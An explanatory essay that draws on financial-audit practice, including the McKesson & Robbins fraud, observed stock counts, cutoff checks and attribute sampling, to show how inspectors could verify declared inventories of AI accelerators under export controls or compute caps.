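# Inventory Observation and Sampling in Financial Audits as a Precedent for Verifying AI Chips

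## What an inventory audit checks and why chip inspectors face the same task

In an inventory audit, an outside accountant checks a company's own list of the goods it holds. Auditors have routinely gone into warehouses to do this since the McKesson and Robbins fraud of 1938, in which a large American company reported stock that did not exist. Governments now face a similar task with the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Some governments restrict where those chips may go, and researchers have proposed international limits on how much computing power anyone may assemble. Enforcing either kind of rule requires checking what a holder of chips claims to have. Like an auditor, a chip inspector starts with a list supplied by the party that stands to gain if the list is wrong.

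Here, the operator is the company or state body that holds the chips and keeps the records, and the inspector is the outside party who checks both. The book record is the operator's own list, which for chips is a declared inventory of machines and their serial numbers.

A company's motive for lying about stock comes from a piece of arithmetic. Accountants can work out what a year's sales cost the company from the stock at either end of the year:

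cost of goods sold = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

A company that opens with $100 million of inventory, buys $500 million more and closes with $120 million has a cost of goods sold of $480 million. If it records its closing inventory as $150 million instead, that cost drops to $450 million and profit before tax rises by $30 million without any extra sales. In AICPA's *Audit of Inventories* (1986), a study group from the American and Canadian institutes of accountants wrote that errors on the day of the count normally misstate inventory and gross profit by equal amounts.

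### Existence and completeness

The study group divided a company's statement about its stock into separate claims, which auditors call assertions. The two that matter most here are existence, meaning that all the stock in the book record is really there, and completeness, meaning that the record includes all the stock that is there. The others concern ownership, value and presentation. *AS 1105*, the current American standard on audit evidence, has the same two assertions and ties existence to a given date. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

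Existence means that every item in the record is on the floor, and completeness means that every item on the floor is in the record. A record can meet either condition without meeting the other, and it is correct only when it meets both.

Suppose an operator's record lists five servers, numbered 101 to 105. The room also contains five servers, but they are numbered 101, 102, 103, 104 and 106.

| Server | In the book record | On the floor | Test that finds the fault |
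|---|---|---|---|
| 101–104 | Yes | Yes | No fault |
| 105 | Yes | No | Book-to-floor |
| 106 | No | Yes | Floor-to-book |

Suppose a record lists five servers and the room holds five, but recorded server 105 is missing and unrecorded server 106 is present. An inspector who only counts the servers will find no discrepancy. In a book-to-floor test, the inspector picks entries from the record and looks for the items. This test can reveal that 105 is missing, but it cannot detect 106, which has no entry to pick. In a floor-to-book test, the inspector picks items on the floor and looks for their entries. This can reveal that 106 is unrecorded, but it cannot detect the absence of 105 because the inspector picks only from items that are present. Doing either test more thoroughly does not enable it to detect the fault it misses.

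Auditing standards therefore call for both. The international standard on stock counts, as reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, describes tracing items from the count records to the stock and from the stock to the count records. The working names for these two directions are still in use. In its review of the US Senate's furniture programme, the Architect of the Capitol Office of Inspector General recommended a complete "book to floor and floor to book" count. Under PCAOB's *AS 2510*, an auditor can never establish how much stock a client has in its possession by testing the accounting records alone, and must make or watch some physical counts.

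The two faults often occur together. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran both tests on Air Force equipment held by contractors. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) reports that at one site in Florida, staff selected 58 entries from the Air Force's record and could not find 14 of the items, all of which the contractor had already returned. They also picked 38 items from the floor, and 4 of those had no proper entry. At a site in Texas, 31 of 68 entries were wrong. Eleven were for missing items, and most of the others gave the wrong quantity. Of the 36 items staff picked from the floor there, they could not trace 27 to the record.

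Six of those 27 failed for a reason that bears directly on chips. The Air Force's system held no serial numbers, only stock numbers that every item of a type shares, so each of the six could have matched any of several entries. Without a serial number an inspector can establish that some machine of the right kind is present, and an operator could show the same machine twice. (GAO reported all this as faulty record-keeping. The Air Force kept the book and the contractors held the goods, so the list did not come from the holder, as it would in a chip inspection.)

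GAO's staff used the items they drew from the record to estimate an error rate for the whole record, which was about 24 percent at the Florida site. They made no such estimate from the items they picked on the floor. This difference is hard to avoid, because an inspector can draw at random from the numbered items in a record but has no list of the items missing from it. An inspector with a floor plan could partly make up for this by drawing rack positions at random, but only in the rooms on the plan.

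### What an auditor promises

An external auditor is an accounting firm, independent of a company's management, that gives an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fairly stated. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company's board appoints the firm and sets its fee. In Britain, shareholders vote on the appointment. The company pays in both countries, and critics have long objected that the firm depends on the client it judges for income. In American federal agencies, an inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency, is instead responsible for the audit and may hire outside firms. The Department of Defense's inspector general hired nine for the 2018 audit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense First Agency-wide Financial Audit (FY2018)*.

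A chip inspector would probably come from a government or a treaty body, and so would largely avoid the conflict of interest that arises when auditors are paid by the companies they audit. But the inspector may lack the auditor's leverage. A listed company needs its auditor's signature, which the auditor can withhold if it cannot see the stock. A chip operator needs the inspector's approval only if something it wants, such as the next shipment of chips, depends on that approval.

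The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence, but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough, alone or together with others, to change the judgement of a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. Auditors consider materiality from the start. The AICPA study group advised them not to give undue attention to any location where the possible errors, added to errors elsewhere, would still be immaterial.

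That advice fits some chip rules better than others. A server full of AI chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is a small sum in the accounts of a company with billions in assets, but under export controls that one server may be enough for a violation. A cap on computing power leaves more room for error, because the threshold can be the number of hidden chips that would let an operator do what the cap forbids. An inspector has to set that number before deciding how much to check, and can't take it from accounting.

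Auditors test only part of the stock, usually a very small part according to the AICPA study group, both to limit cost and because the company has normally counted everything already. GAO's *Best Practices in Achieving Consistent, Accurate Physical Counts of Inventory* (2002) examined 12 sites of seven large companies. Only one site used sampling in place of a full count, and it did so for a very small portion of its stock, after several years of highly accurate results. The auditor typically watches the company's full count and recounts enough of it to judge whether the company's people are following sound procedures. The study group called this a compliance approach. If the procedures are poor or the recounts turn up errors, the auditor moves to a substantive approach, which involves more test counts, chosen so that the auditor can use the errors found to estimate the error in the whole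 stock.

An inspector who suspects deliberate concealment has little reason to rely on the operator's procedures and would have to begin with the substantive approach, which requires a larger sample. In the five-server example, an inspector who draws two entries at random has a 40 percent chance of drawing 105.

Sampling is also optional. The PCAOB lets auditors test every item, and considers this suitable when there are a few high-value items or when the procedure can be automated. AI chips come closer to meeting both conditions than most inventory does.

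### Accelerators, servers and proof of identity

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. Operators seldom handle accelerators individually. The chips sit in servers, which are computers that slide into tall racks, and a common design puts eight accelerators in one server. A data center may hold many thousands of accelerators.

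Accountants would classify these accelerators as equipment, since inventory strictly means goods for sale, goods in production, and materials. The distinction matters little here because GAO noted that many of the same counting practices could also be used for property and equipment. Accelerators also have several of the features that the AICPA's group associated with a high risk of error before any controls apply. They are expensive for their size, easy to carry away, and quick to become obsolete.

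Servers and accelerators usually have separate serial numbers, so the inspector must decide which to count. Five servers with eight accelerators each could be counted as five items or forty. If the inspector checks only the serial numbers on the server cases, an operator can remove the accelerators, leave the cases in the rack, and still pass. A label also doesn't prove much about what is inside, and in 2026 prosecutors brought cases over dummy AI servers staged for inspectors. The PCAOB's general caution about observation applies to chip inspections too. What an auditor observes holds only for the time of the observation, and people may act differently when they are watched.

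Attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key, is stronger evidence than a label. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip returns it with a signature that only its secret key can produce, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A forger who has only copied the label can't produce that signature, and replaying an old answer fails because the number changes with each check.

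An inspector could run this check on every accelerator in the book record, which is the kind of automated full test that the PCAOB has in mind. A valid answer shows that a genuine chip replied, but the inspector still has to confirm that the reply came from the machine in the room and not from elsewhere over a network. The check also works only on chips that have power and a connection. The inspector will get no answer from a chip that is unplugged in a crate or kept in a building they do not know about. Attestation therefore helps far more to show that the recorded chips exist than to show that the record is complete.

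### Chips claimed but absent, chips present but hidden

Which of the two matters more depends on the rule the operator wants to break. Export controls bar certain countries and companies from receiving advanced chips. A company in a permitted country can evade the controls by buying accelerators, passing them on to a barred buyer, and continuing to list the chips as its own. Its record then includes chips that are absent, like server 105, and the book-to-floor test is the one that can expose them.

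An operator under a limit on computing power has the opposite incentive. It wants to seem to hold less than it does, so it leaves chips off the record. A book-to-floor test would find every listed machine in its place but miss the hidden ones, like server 106.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) deal mainly with this second case. They suggest that inspectors visiting data centers catalogue chip identifiers and match them to the declared inventory, and they note that hiding unauthorised hardware could defeat such visits. For diversion in trade, they point to the US State Department's checks on defence exports before and after shipment as a model for tracking AI hardware.

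Hidden chips are the harder problem. When the inspector asks for server 105, the operator must produce it or explain its absence, and either response is informative. But an operator can hide server 106 by not mentioning it. The floor-to-book test can reveal a hidden server only if the inspector is at the site where it is kept, which is why the AICPA group stressed that an auditor must know of every location where a client keeps stock. To find undeclared sites, the inspector needs evidence from outside the operator's books. Wasil and colleagues list customs data, electricity use and satellite images among the possible sources, and describe ways an operator could evade each, such as using older chips or putting a data center underground.

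Ownership matters less to a chip inspector than to an auditor. An auditor checks that the company's inventory total excludes goods on its premises that belong to someone else. Data centers often house customers' machines, and those machines would count toward a cap on computing power regardless of who owns them.

Auditors have more experience with goods that are listed but absent than with goods that are present but unlisted. Listing false stock raises reported profit, so the best-known inventory frauds involve absent goods, and the methods developed in response apply most directly to diverted chips. Companies do sometimes leave goods off the list, usually to report a smaller profit and pay less tax, so auditors have also had reason to test whether the list is complete. But a merchant must eventually sell hidden stock, which leaves a trace in the accounts, whereas an operator can run a hidden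 accelerator for years without selling it.

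## The McKesson and Robbins fraud of 1938 and the observed count that followed

Until the end of the 1930s, an American auditor could approve a company's inventory without seeing any of it. According to the AICPA study group, auditors usually examined only the records and declined responsibility for quantities, saying they were not qualified to identify and measure everything their clients dealt in. *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference* (Foster and Strauch, 2009) describes auditors relying on written representations to support the value of inventory.

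Some accountants also attended the count or watched the client's staff recount a few items, usually by arrangement with the client. After hearings in 1939 on McKesson & Robbins, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a large part of the profession had confined its checks to the records, while others of equal standing held that auditors should have physical contact with the stock. The SEC published these findings in December 1940 and later reprinted them in a collection of its accounting releases, SEC (1968).

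### A trade in drugs that did not exist

McKesson & Robbins was a drug company more than a century old, with shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud under his own name. Three of his brothers, also using false names, helped him fake a foreign trade in crude drugs, the raw materials of medicines. One was assistant treasurer, another ran shipping, receiving and warehousing at the company's plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and the third worked outside the company.

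In the version of the fraud that began in mid-1935, McKesson appeared to buy the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which supposedly kept them in their own warehouses until McKesson sold them. A sales agent, W.W. Smith & Company, appeared to find the foreign buyers and ship to them straight from Canada. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, appeared to pay the suppliers and collect from the buyers. All seven firms were fictions or fronts that Coster used to support the false transactions. The foreign buyers were real companies, but they had done no business of this kind with McKesson. Under this arrangement, McKesson's honest employees had no reason to expect the drugs to pass through Bridgeport.

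The auditors saw a great deal of paperwork. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the forerunner of the AICPA, described it in a confidential statement to members during the hearings.

| Claim in McKesson's books | Paper the auditors saw |
|---|---|
| McKesson bought the drugs | Purchase orders and suppliers' invoices |
| The suppliers were holding the drugs for McKesson | Letters from the suppliers, mailed directly to the auditors' offices |
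| The agent sold and shipped the drugs abroad | Copies of sales invoices, and shipping advices |
| The buyers paid | Statements and credit advices from Manning & Company |
| The agent would make good unpaid debts of up to $900,000 | The agency contract, a guarantee from the agent's supposed parent company in Liverpool, and a credit report on that parent |

By March 1939 all of this appeared to be false or forged. Foster and Strauch describe how the brothers produced it. Arthur Musica, the brother who worked outside the company, wrote the letters in Brooklyn and kept a separate typewriter for each dummy firm. He sent most of them to an office in Montreal, where a typist put each one in a new envelope and mailed it to Coster. McKesson's regular accounting and stock-record departments then entered the transactions in the same books as the company's genuine trade.

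Plenty of genuine trade helped conceal the false entries. Coster shot himself on 16 December 1938, less than two weeks after the exposure, but the company survived. According to TIME's *McKesson Leaves the Court*, McKesson was ready to leave the bankruptcy courts after 26 months, with the best sales and profits in its history.

Sources disagree on how much was false, but the SEC and the American Institute of Accountants both gave figures of $10 million for fictitious inventory and $9 million for fictitious customer debts. With another $75,000 supposedly in the bank, the SEC's total came to about $19 million at the end of 1937, or about 22 percent of total assets of just over $87 million. By the time the fraud was exposed, the fictitious part had grown to about $21 million. The Institute put the inventory on the balance sheet at $44.3 million, so nearly a quarter of the reported stock did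 not exist.

The AICPA study group later put the $19 million at about 25 percent of total assets, which is inconsistent with the SEC's total. Foster and Strauch say customers' debts were overstated by more than $8 million. TIME's *After McKesson's*, written soon after the scandal broke, reports $18 million in fictitious inventories, a figure that probably combines the stock and the debts. The SEC's figures are the safest to use because they come from its own investigation and agree with the institute's.

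### Why auditors who examined the paper passed it

The auditor was Price, Waterhouse & Co., which had served Coster's companies for 14 years. Its staff spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, so lack of effort does not explain why they missed the fraud.

For the years up to 1934, the company's books recorded the crude drugs as stored at Bridgeport. The auditors received inventory sheets that employees had signed or initialled, compared some entries with the company's running stock record, and checked the arithmetic. They compared prices with purchase invoices, trade journals and later sales invoices. At least two company officials also certified the quantity and condition of the stock. When the books began to record the drugs as stored in Canada, the auditors added the suppliers' letters to these checks and otherwise kept the same procedures.

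Each of these steps compares one document with another, and the conspirators controlled the contents of both. An auditor can confirm a price per pound in a trade journal without learning whether the inventory exists. The suppliers' letters looked like better evidence because they came from outside the company and went straight to the auditors, but they were forged, and the auditors had no independent knowledge of the suppliers.

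The auditors made limited inspections of inventory, but not in the two units with the fictitious trade. According to the SEC, they spent about 97 percent of their time on the other parts of the company, mostly wholesale houses, which accounted for about 70 percent of its reported assets. The two units accounted for the remaining 30 percent and got about 3 percent of the time.

Coster also helped decide what the auditors did. He or the controller appointed them each year by letter, and their detailed report went to him. When they brought up writing to customers to confirm their debts, he asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary anyway because the accounts seemed in excellent condition. A chip inspector would be in a similar position if the operator could choose which records and rooms the inspection covered.

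Price, Waterhouse argued that nobody could expect an ordinary audit to detect a conspiracy led by a company's president, with helpers inside and outside the company. It said such cases were too rare to justify the cost of the extra work needed to catch them. Some people concluded that only a check of every transaction would have exposed the fraud.

The SEC disagreed. If the same staff had checked every transaction, they would have read more of the same kinds of false documents and had little more reason to doubt them. This is the most useful finding in the case for anyone checking chips. An inspector who has examined a tenth of an operator's purchase invoices and doubts them gains little by asking for the rest, and instead needs evidence that did not come from the operator.

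In the SEC's view, the auditors could have had such evidence cheaply. They needed no meticulous count, only to question the employees who had supposedly taken the inventory and to look for themselves whether there was one. That is convincing for the years when the drugs were supposedly at Bridgeport. After the books moved them to Canada, a visitor to Bridgeport would not have expected to find them, and the auditors would have had to go to the suppliers' addresses. (The SEC did say that they should have established by independent means whether the agents in the trade were reliable.)

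The SEC found that the firm's audits had largely followed the procedures the profession then considered mandatory, but that its staff had not shown the vigilance and curiosity that the textbooks recommended. It concluded that regular inspection of stock and confirmation of customers' debts, both then optional, should have exposed the overstatement.

### The rule of 1939

The profession changed the rule before the SEC reported. In February 1939 an editorial in the *Journal of Accountancy*, quoted in Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1*, compared the publicity about the fraud to a torrent of cold water. On 9 May the council of the American Institute of Accountants adopted a report called "Extensions of Auditing Procedure". The institute's members approved a revised version in September, and it opens the institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948).

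The committee that recommended the new steps wrote that existing methods had proved sufficient with very few exceptions and that the steps would cost businesses money. It recommended them because of what it called a widespread demand. From then on, where inventory was a material part of the accounts, generally accepted procedure required the auditor or a representative to attend the count "wherever practicable and reasonable". The auditor was to observe and ask questions until satisfied that the company was counting properly and that its figures could be relied on.

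The phrase "physical tests" of quantities in the May report caused confusion, as did the question of how much responsibility auditors were taking on. The September version clarified that the phrase included attending the count, watching the methods, asking questions, and requiring the company's staff to recount items under observation. The company still did the counting and remained responsible for the result. The auditor judged whether management's claims were credible, and did not act as a valuer or an expert in materials.

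The rule was therefore fairly mild, since the auditor had to be in the warehouse to watch the count but the client still organised it. For goods held by outside custodians, a letter from the custodian was still enough unless the amount was a significant part of the company's assets, in which case the auditor had to make further inquiries. Price, Waterhouse had already received such letters about the Canadian stock, so for that stock the rule would have added only the further inquiries.

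Auditors also had to decide what to tell readers when they had not attended the inventory count. The May report called for disclosure whenever the auditor had omitted the new steps. In September the institute limited this to cases where the auditor was making an exception in the opinion, because other such remarks had cast unwarranted doubt on sound accounts. In 1940 the SEC was stricter and wanted auditors to name any generally accepted procedure they had omitted and explain why. It let the profession set the procedures, but kept open the possibility of writing detailed rules if this worked poorly.

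Before 1939, ordinary audit practice did not require auditors to observe inventory. Under the first paragraph of AS 2510, the current American standard for listed companies, an auditor who gives an opinion without observing the inventory "has the burden of justifying the opinion expressed". Most of the standard is older than the PCAOB. The same text appears in the version it replaced, PCAOB's *AU Section 331 Inventories* (1972), whose notes trace the first paragraph's present wording to an amendment for financial years ending after 15 June 1992.

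The international equivalent is ISA 501, which requires the auditor to attend the count when inventory is material, unless attendance is impracticable. A practice note from Chartered Accountants Ireland lists four duties at the count: evaluate management's instructions, observe the staff carrying them out, inspect the inventory, and perform test counts. Afterwards, the auditor must check that the final inventory records match the count results. AU-C 501, the AICPA's standard for American companies outside the PCAOB's remit, has similar requirements.

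Auditors sometimes have good reasons for not attending a count. The AICPA study group listed remote locations, bad weather, hazardous materials and confidentiality, including secret processes and confidential government contracts. Companies would probably often cite confidentiality to chip inspectors. For confidential goods, the study group suggested relying on the company's internal controls, seeking confirmation from third-party inspectors who have access, and reviewing purchase, production and sales records. An auditor who is still not satisfied has to consider whether the limit on the work affects the audit report.

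### Preparing the count

The standards only briefly describe what happens during a count. The AICPA study describes it most fully, but the study is practical guidance and does not bind auditors. Most of its steps can be understood as checks against a particular false claim that a company or a dishonest employee might make.

The company normally writes instructions for the count, and the auditor reads them beforehand and suggests changes. Mistakes are hard to correct later because the auditor normally has one chance to see the stock at that date. Touring the premises shortly before the count helps the auditor identify areas that will be hard to count.

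The instructions should pair a counter who knows the goods with one who is independent of them. This guards against a storekeeper who has been stealing and would report the missing goods as present. The study group warned more generally about anyone with access to both the goods and their records, since that person can take something and then cover it up. The instructions should also keep goods that belong to others separate. Otherwise, a company could count stock it holds on consignment, which the supplier still owns, as its own.

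Employees who know the stock then attach a numbered two-part tag to each lot of goods. The counters leave one part on the lot and return the other to a supervisor, who records the numbers issued and returned. A lot without a tag has probably been missed, and a lot that already has one should not be counted again.

The numbering also makes it harder to invent stock after the auditor has left. Suppose the supervisor issues tags 1 to 400, the teams use 1 to 388, and the auditor records that the last twelve came back blank. If the company's final list contains 200 cases under tag 391, the auditor knows that no team counted them that day.

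Tags do not suit every kind of inventory. Staff usually mark lumber and steel coils with chalk as they count them. The auditor may need geometric calculations or an aerial survey to measure piles of coal or sugar, and a measuring stick for liquids in a tank. A server already carries a serial number that identifies it, as a tag would, but the number does not show whether anyone has counted the machine.

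### Freezing movements

A count is useful only if it is compared with records from the same moment, which accountants call the cutoff. Ideally nothing moves during the count. If the company can't stop receiving, shipping or production, it has to log what moves so that each movement is correctly placed before or after the cutoff. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, the British and Irish version of the international standard, gives control over movement before, during and after the count as an example of what the auditor should watch.

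A company can use the cutoff to raise its profit without inventing any goods. Suppose it takes delivery of $1 million of stock on 31 December, counts it that night, and records the purchase in January. The goods are in the closing stock but not in the year's purchases, so the cost of goods sold is $1 million too low and the year's profit before tax is $1 million too high.

A company can also use sales to overstate its profit in a similar way. For example, it might record a sale on 31 December of goods that cost it $300,000 while they are still in the warehouse, where the counters include them. The company then reports the revenue but also keeps the goods in closing stock, which overstates its profit by $300,000. Under the study group's rules, the count must exclude goods recorded as sold but not yet shipped, and the inventory figure must include goods recorded as purchased but not yet received.

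To check this, the auditor visits the receiving and shipping areas during the count and notes the last ticket number used in each, along with any unused numbers. If the last shipping ticket was number 5120, goods shipped on tickets up to 5120 should be excluded from the inventory, and goods shipped on later tickets should be included. Afterwards the auditor takes at least the last few documents before the cutoff and the first few after it, and traces them to the accounts. If the company stores or ships goods in trailers or freight cars, the auditor also lists which are full and which are empty.

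If a company counts one warehouse on Monday and another on Tuesday, pallets trucked overnight from the first to the second can be counted twice. For this reason, the study group considered cutoff especially important when counts take place on different dates. Servers fit in a van, so they could be double-counted in the same way. An inspector who records serial numbers at both sites would notice the repeat, unless someone had changed the labels in transit.

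### On the floor

During the count, the auditor accompanies the company's staff to see whether they follow the instructions, because even a careful written procedure may not be followed in practice. The auditor need not stay throughout. For a count that runs continuously over three days, the study group suggested that attending one shift each day might be enough, with inquiries and later inspections to cover the rest. It also cautioned that standards can vary within a single count, and that errors are more likely on high shelves and in dirty areas.

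According to ISA 501 guidance reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, auditors can attend an inventory count as part of either a compliance approach, which relies on the company's own count, or a substantive approach. Watching the counters matters less under the substantive approach because the auditor relies more on test counts and can vary when to make them.

In a test count, the auditor recounts a lot and compares the result with the company's figure. The book-to-floor and floor-to-book tests use the tags and count sheets instead of the book record. A tag may have no goods to match it, or list 500 units where there are 50, and a lot on the floor may have no tag. The AICPA study group advised auditors to include work by every count team, awkward areas as well as convenient ones, and often the items of highest value. How many lots to choose is a statistical question, covered in the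 next section.

As far as possible, the company should not know which items the auditor has tested. Otherwise a dishonest manager could leave the figures for those items alone and inflate the others.

The study group insisted that it is not sufficient for the company to correct only the mistakes the auditor happened to find, since they are unlikely to be the only ones. The auditor also has to consider how large the total error might be and, if possible, extend the test counts until it is clear where the errors come from. If they all come from one team, a recount of that team's area may be enough.

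An auditor can count boxes correctly and still get the number of goods wrong, so auditors look for empty containers and for what accountants call hollow squares, which are stacks with a gap in the middle. A solid block of boxes six wide, six deep and four high contains 144 boxes. If the company builds only the four outer walls, it needs 20 boxes for each layer, or 80 in all, and the block looks the same from the floor. Somebody has to look down from above or pull boxes out to find the gap.

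Musica had once been caught by this kind of check. In 1913, he was borrowing from banks against shipments of human hair, which was then in demand for women's hairstyles. According to Foster and Strauch, one bank noticed signs of tampering on the invoices, and investigators found barbershop sweepings in the crates. The goods had been invoiced at $370,000 but were worth $250.

The study group expected auditors to ask for some containers to be opened and some stock to be moved, but only on a limited basis. That is reasonable when the auditor has no particular reason for suspicion, but less reassuring when concealment is the main concern, as it would be for a chip inspector deciding how many server cases to open. Opening a case may also not be enough if the inspector can't recognise what is inside. For some kinds of stock, including electronic components, the study group suggested that auditors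 consider using a specialist.

### From count sheets to the final list

The company usually finishes its final inventory list days or weeks after the count. Even if the count was honest, a manager can falsify the total in that time by adding lines, changing quantities or leaving out count sheets.

Auditors protect themselves by keeping independent evidence of what the count records contained. Before leaving, the auditor notes the tag numbers used, or the number of count sheets, and asks the company to draw lines through the blank spaces on each sheet so that nobody can fill them in later. Photocopying the sheets is better still. If copying them all is impractical, the auditor can put an identifying mark on each sheet and copy a selection. The notes should also include some lots that the auditor has seen but not recounted.

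When the final list arrives, the auditor compares it with these papers to find additions (entries with no original sheet or tag) and omissions (sheets or tags missing from the list). The auditor also checks that the test counts appear with the right descriptions and quantities, and looks for erasures in the spaces that were blank.

Auditors also need to check the arithmetic, since the company may have converted pounds into pieces, multiplied quantities by prices, and added up many pages. For large items, comparing quantities with the previous year's may reveal a change that needs explaining.

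A chip inspector would face the same gap between the visit and the final declaration. If the operator's list is a computer file, the inspector would want a copy before leaving the site. Otherwise the operator could change the file and present the new version as the one the inspector had checked.

### When the count falls on another date

Companies often count their stock on a day other than the last day of their financial year. In 1939 the institute doubted that the profession would be able to attend every count, because so many companies closed their books on 31 December. It encouraged companies to end their financial year at a natural point in their business cycle and to keep better running records of stock.

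If the count comes early, the company rolls it forward to the end of the year:

stock at year-end = stock counted + goods received since the count − goods shipped since the count

A company that counts 1,000 units on 30 November, receives 300 in December and ships 400 should have 900 at the end of the year. If it omits 150 of the shipped units from its records, it reports 1,050. If it counts in January instead, it works backwards from the count, subtracting what it has received since year-end and adding what it has shipped. It can then inflate the year-end figure by inventing January shipments or hiding January receipts.

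The auditor saw the 1,000 units in November, but the other two numbers come from documents, the kind of evidence that failed at McKesson. The longer the gap, the more of the final figure depends on those documents. The auditor can test them, repeat the cutoff checks at both dates, and examine the company's controls over purchases and sales. The AICPA study group considered this situation undesirable when the company has neither running stock records nor an accounting system that tracks the cost of its stock, because the auditor might never be satisfied about the transactions in between.

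The study group was generally less concerned about errors in this interval than about errors in the count itself, because most errors in the interval have a smaller effect on profit. An unrecorded shipment, for example, usually leaves out both the sale and its cost. This reasoning doesn't carry over to chip inspections, where a server that leaves the building unrecorded is missing regardless of the effect on profit.

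### Perpetual records and counts by sample

A perpetual inventory record is a running list that the company updates whenever goods arrive or leave, so it shows the quantity that should be on hand on any day. The 1939 rule accepted such records if they were well kept and the company either made a complete count at another time of year or compared every item with the record at least once a year. The auditor could then choose which dates to attend. Paragraph .10 of AS 2510 has a similar provision, which normally lets the auditor observe during or after the period under audit.

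A company makes a perpetual inventory record trustworthy by comparing it with the goods. McKesson's auditors compared the inventory sheets with the company's perpetual record, but that record included false purchases and sales along with the real ones. Without counts, a perpetual record may also become inaccurate even if no one falsifies it, because theft and waste go unrecorded. When a count shows a difference, the company should investigate it and correct the record.

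An operator's declared list of chips would probably be a perpetual record, since a data center adds and replaces machines all year. This would favour the inspector, who could then check the list against the chips on any date. An operator who knows that the only count is on 31 December can have every chip in place that day and move them afterwards. If the inspector can choose the date, the operator has to keep the list and the chips on site matched all year, or at least be able to make them match at short notice.

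Paragraph .11 of AS 2510 also allows for companies whose methods are good enough that they do not count every item each year, some of which estimate their stock from a statistical sample. The auditor must be satisfied that the method gives substantially the same result as a full count and that the sampling plan is statistically valid and properly applied. The auditor must also attend as many of these counts as seem necessary. The obvious abuse is for the company to pick items it knows are on the shelf, instead of sampling at random, and project the good result onto the rest.

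If the auditor is still not satisfied about quantities after these steps, paragraph .12 of the PCAOB standard says that accounting records alone are never enough. The auditor must also make or observe some physical counts, test the transactions between those counts and the date of the accounts, and inspect the records of the company's own counts.

The standard is more lenient about inventory from earlier years. Under paragraph .13, an auditor who did not observe the stock in those years may still accept the figures based on old count records and tests of past transactions and profit margins, but only after becoming satisfied about the current inventory. The first inspection of a data center would raise the same question about chips that the operator says it has already scrapped or sold. An inspector could work in the same order, first checking the machines that are present and then using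 the results to judge how far to trust the older records.

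## Statistical and monetary-unit sampling, 1950s to 1980s

An auditor who recounts part of an inventory has to decide which lots to recount and how many. For a long time auditors made both decisions by experience. They might take the largest lots, or all the entries for one month, and stop when they felt satisfied. Such a judgment sample can turn up errors, but the auditor can't use it to calculate how much error remains in the unexamined part. It can also be predictable, and a client who knows that the auditor always picks the largest lots can keep the false entries small.

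If the auditor draws items at random instead, so that every item has a known chance of selection, probability theory lets the auditor draw conclusions about the whole from the sample. Lewis Carman published the first calculation of sampling risk in accounting in 1933, according to the *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*. The profession's institute took much longer to approve the method. *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession* (Tucker and Lordi, 1997) attributes the institute's interest to dissatisfaction with the traditional approach and to the success of statistical sampling in industry, where large corporations had begun using it in their own accounting. Some accountants also doubted that they could defend a traditional sample in court against a statistician. The institute commissioned legal opinions, which were key to the profession's acceptance of the method.

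In 1962 an AICPA committee declared that auditing standards permitted statistical sampling. Stringer (1972), in *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*, recounts that the committee let auditors judge how precise and how reliable the result must be. The institute later suggested tying precision to materiality, so that the required precision depends on the tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error the auditor will accept in the account. Statistical sampling has remained optional.

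### How many items to draw

The simplest use of random draws is attribute sampling, in which each item passes or fails a test. For example, an entry in a stock record passes if the goods are on the shelf.

Suppose a share p of the entries is false. One random draw lands on a true entry with probability 1 − p. If the auditor makes n draws from a very large record, the chance that all of them land on true entries is

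chance of missing every false entry = (1 − p)^n

An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry needs the chance of missing them all, (1 − p)^n, to be 0.05 or less, where p is the share of entries that are false and n is the number of draws. If 5 percent of the entries are false, the auditor needs 59 draws, which leave a 4.8 percent chance of missing them all, while 58 would leave 5.1 percent. If 1 percent are false, the auditor needs 299. Dividing 3 by p gives a close approximation, 60 and 300 in these two cases, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is just under 0.05.

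Suppose the auditor makes 59 draws and all of them pass. If 5 percent or more of the entries were false, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty, but the record could still contain some false entries.

The formula slightly overstates the number of draws needed from a finite record, because an auditor doesn't put an entry back after checking it. Each true entry drawn leaves fewer true entries to draw next. With K false entries in a record of N, the exact chance of missing them all is a product of n fractions:

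(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The correction matters in a small stock but almost disappears in a large one.

| Entries in the record | Draws needed if 5% are false | Draws needed if 1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 298 |
| Unlimited | 59 | 299 |

A record a hundred times larger does not need a much larger sample if the auditor is looking for the same share of false entries, but it does if the auditor is looking for a fixed number of them. Ten false entries make up 1 percent of a record of 1,000, and 258 draws will probably find one. In a record of 10,000, the same ten make up 0.1 percent, and the auditor needs 2,588 draws for the same chance. If there is only one false entry, the auditor has to check 95 percent of the record for a 95 percent chance of finding it. An inspector would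 therefore save very little by sampling to enforce an export rule that a single diverted server would break.

### When the sample contains a failure

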